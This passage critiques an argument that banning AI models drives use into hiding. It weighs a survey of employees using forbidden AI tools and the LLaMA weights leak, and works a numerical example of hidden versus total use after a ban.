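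Gomes's third piece of evidence is a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity leaders said their organisations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. This is closer to his argument, because it suggests that people ignore bans on useful software. But breaking an employer's rule carries a much smaller penalty than breaking a criminal law, the figure includes organisations that only suspected such use, and the survey doesn't show how many employees would have used the tools without a ban. The LLaMA leak is probably better evidence for Gomes, since it involved weights that the developer had tried to restrict.

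A ban may reduce harm even if it pushes some use out of sight. Suppose 1,000 organisations use a model and a regulator can observe 900 of them. After a ban, 800 stop and 200 continue in secret. The number of hidden users doubles from 100 to 200, but the total falls by four-fifths. The ban would still fail if the few users it was meant to stop were among the 200. To test Gomes's claim, researchers would need to count users before and after a real restriction, including those who moved to foreign services or private machines.
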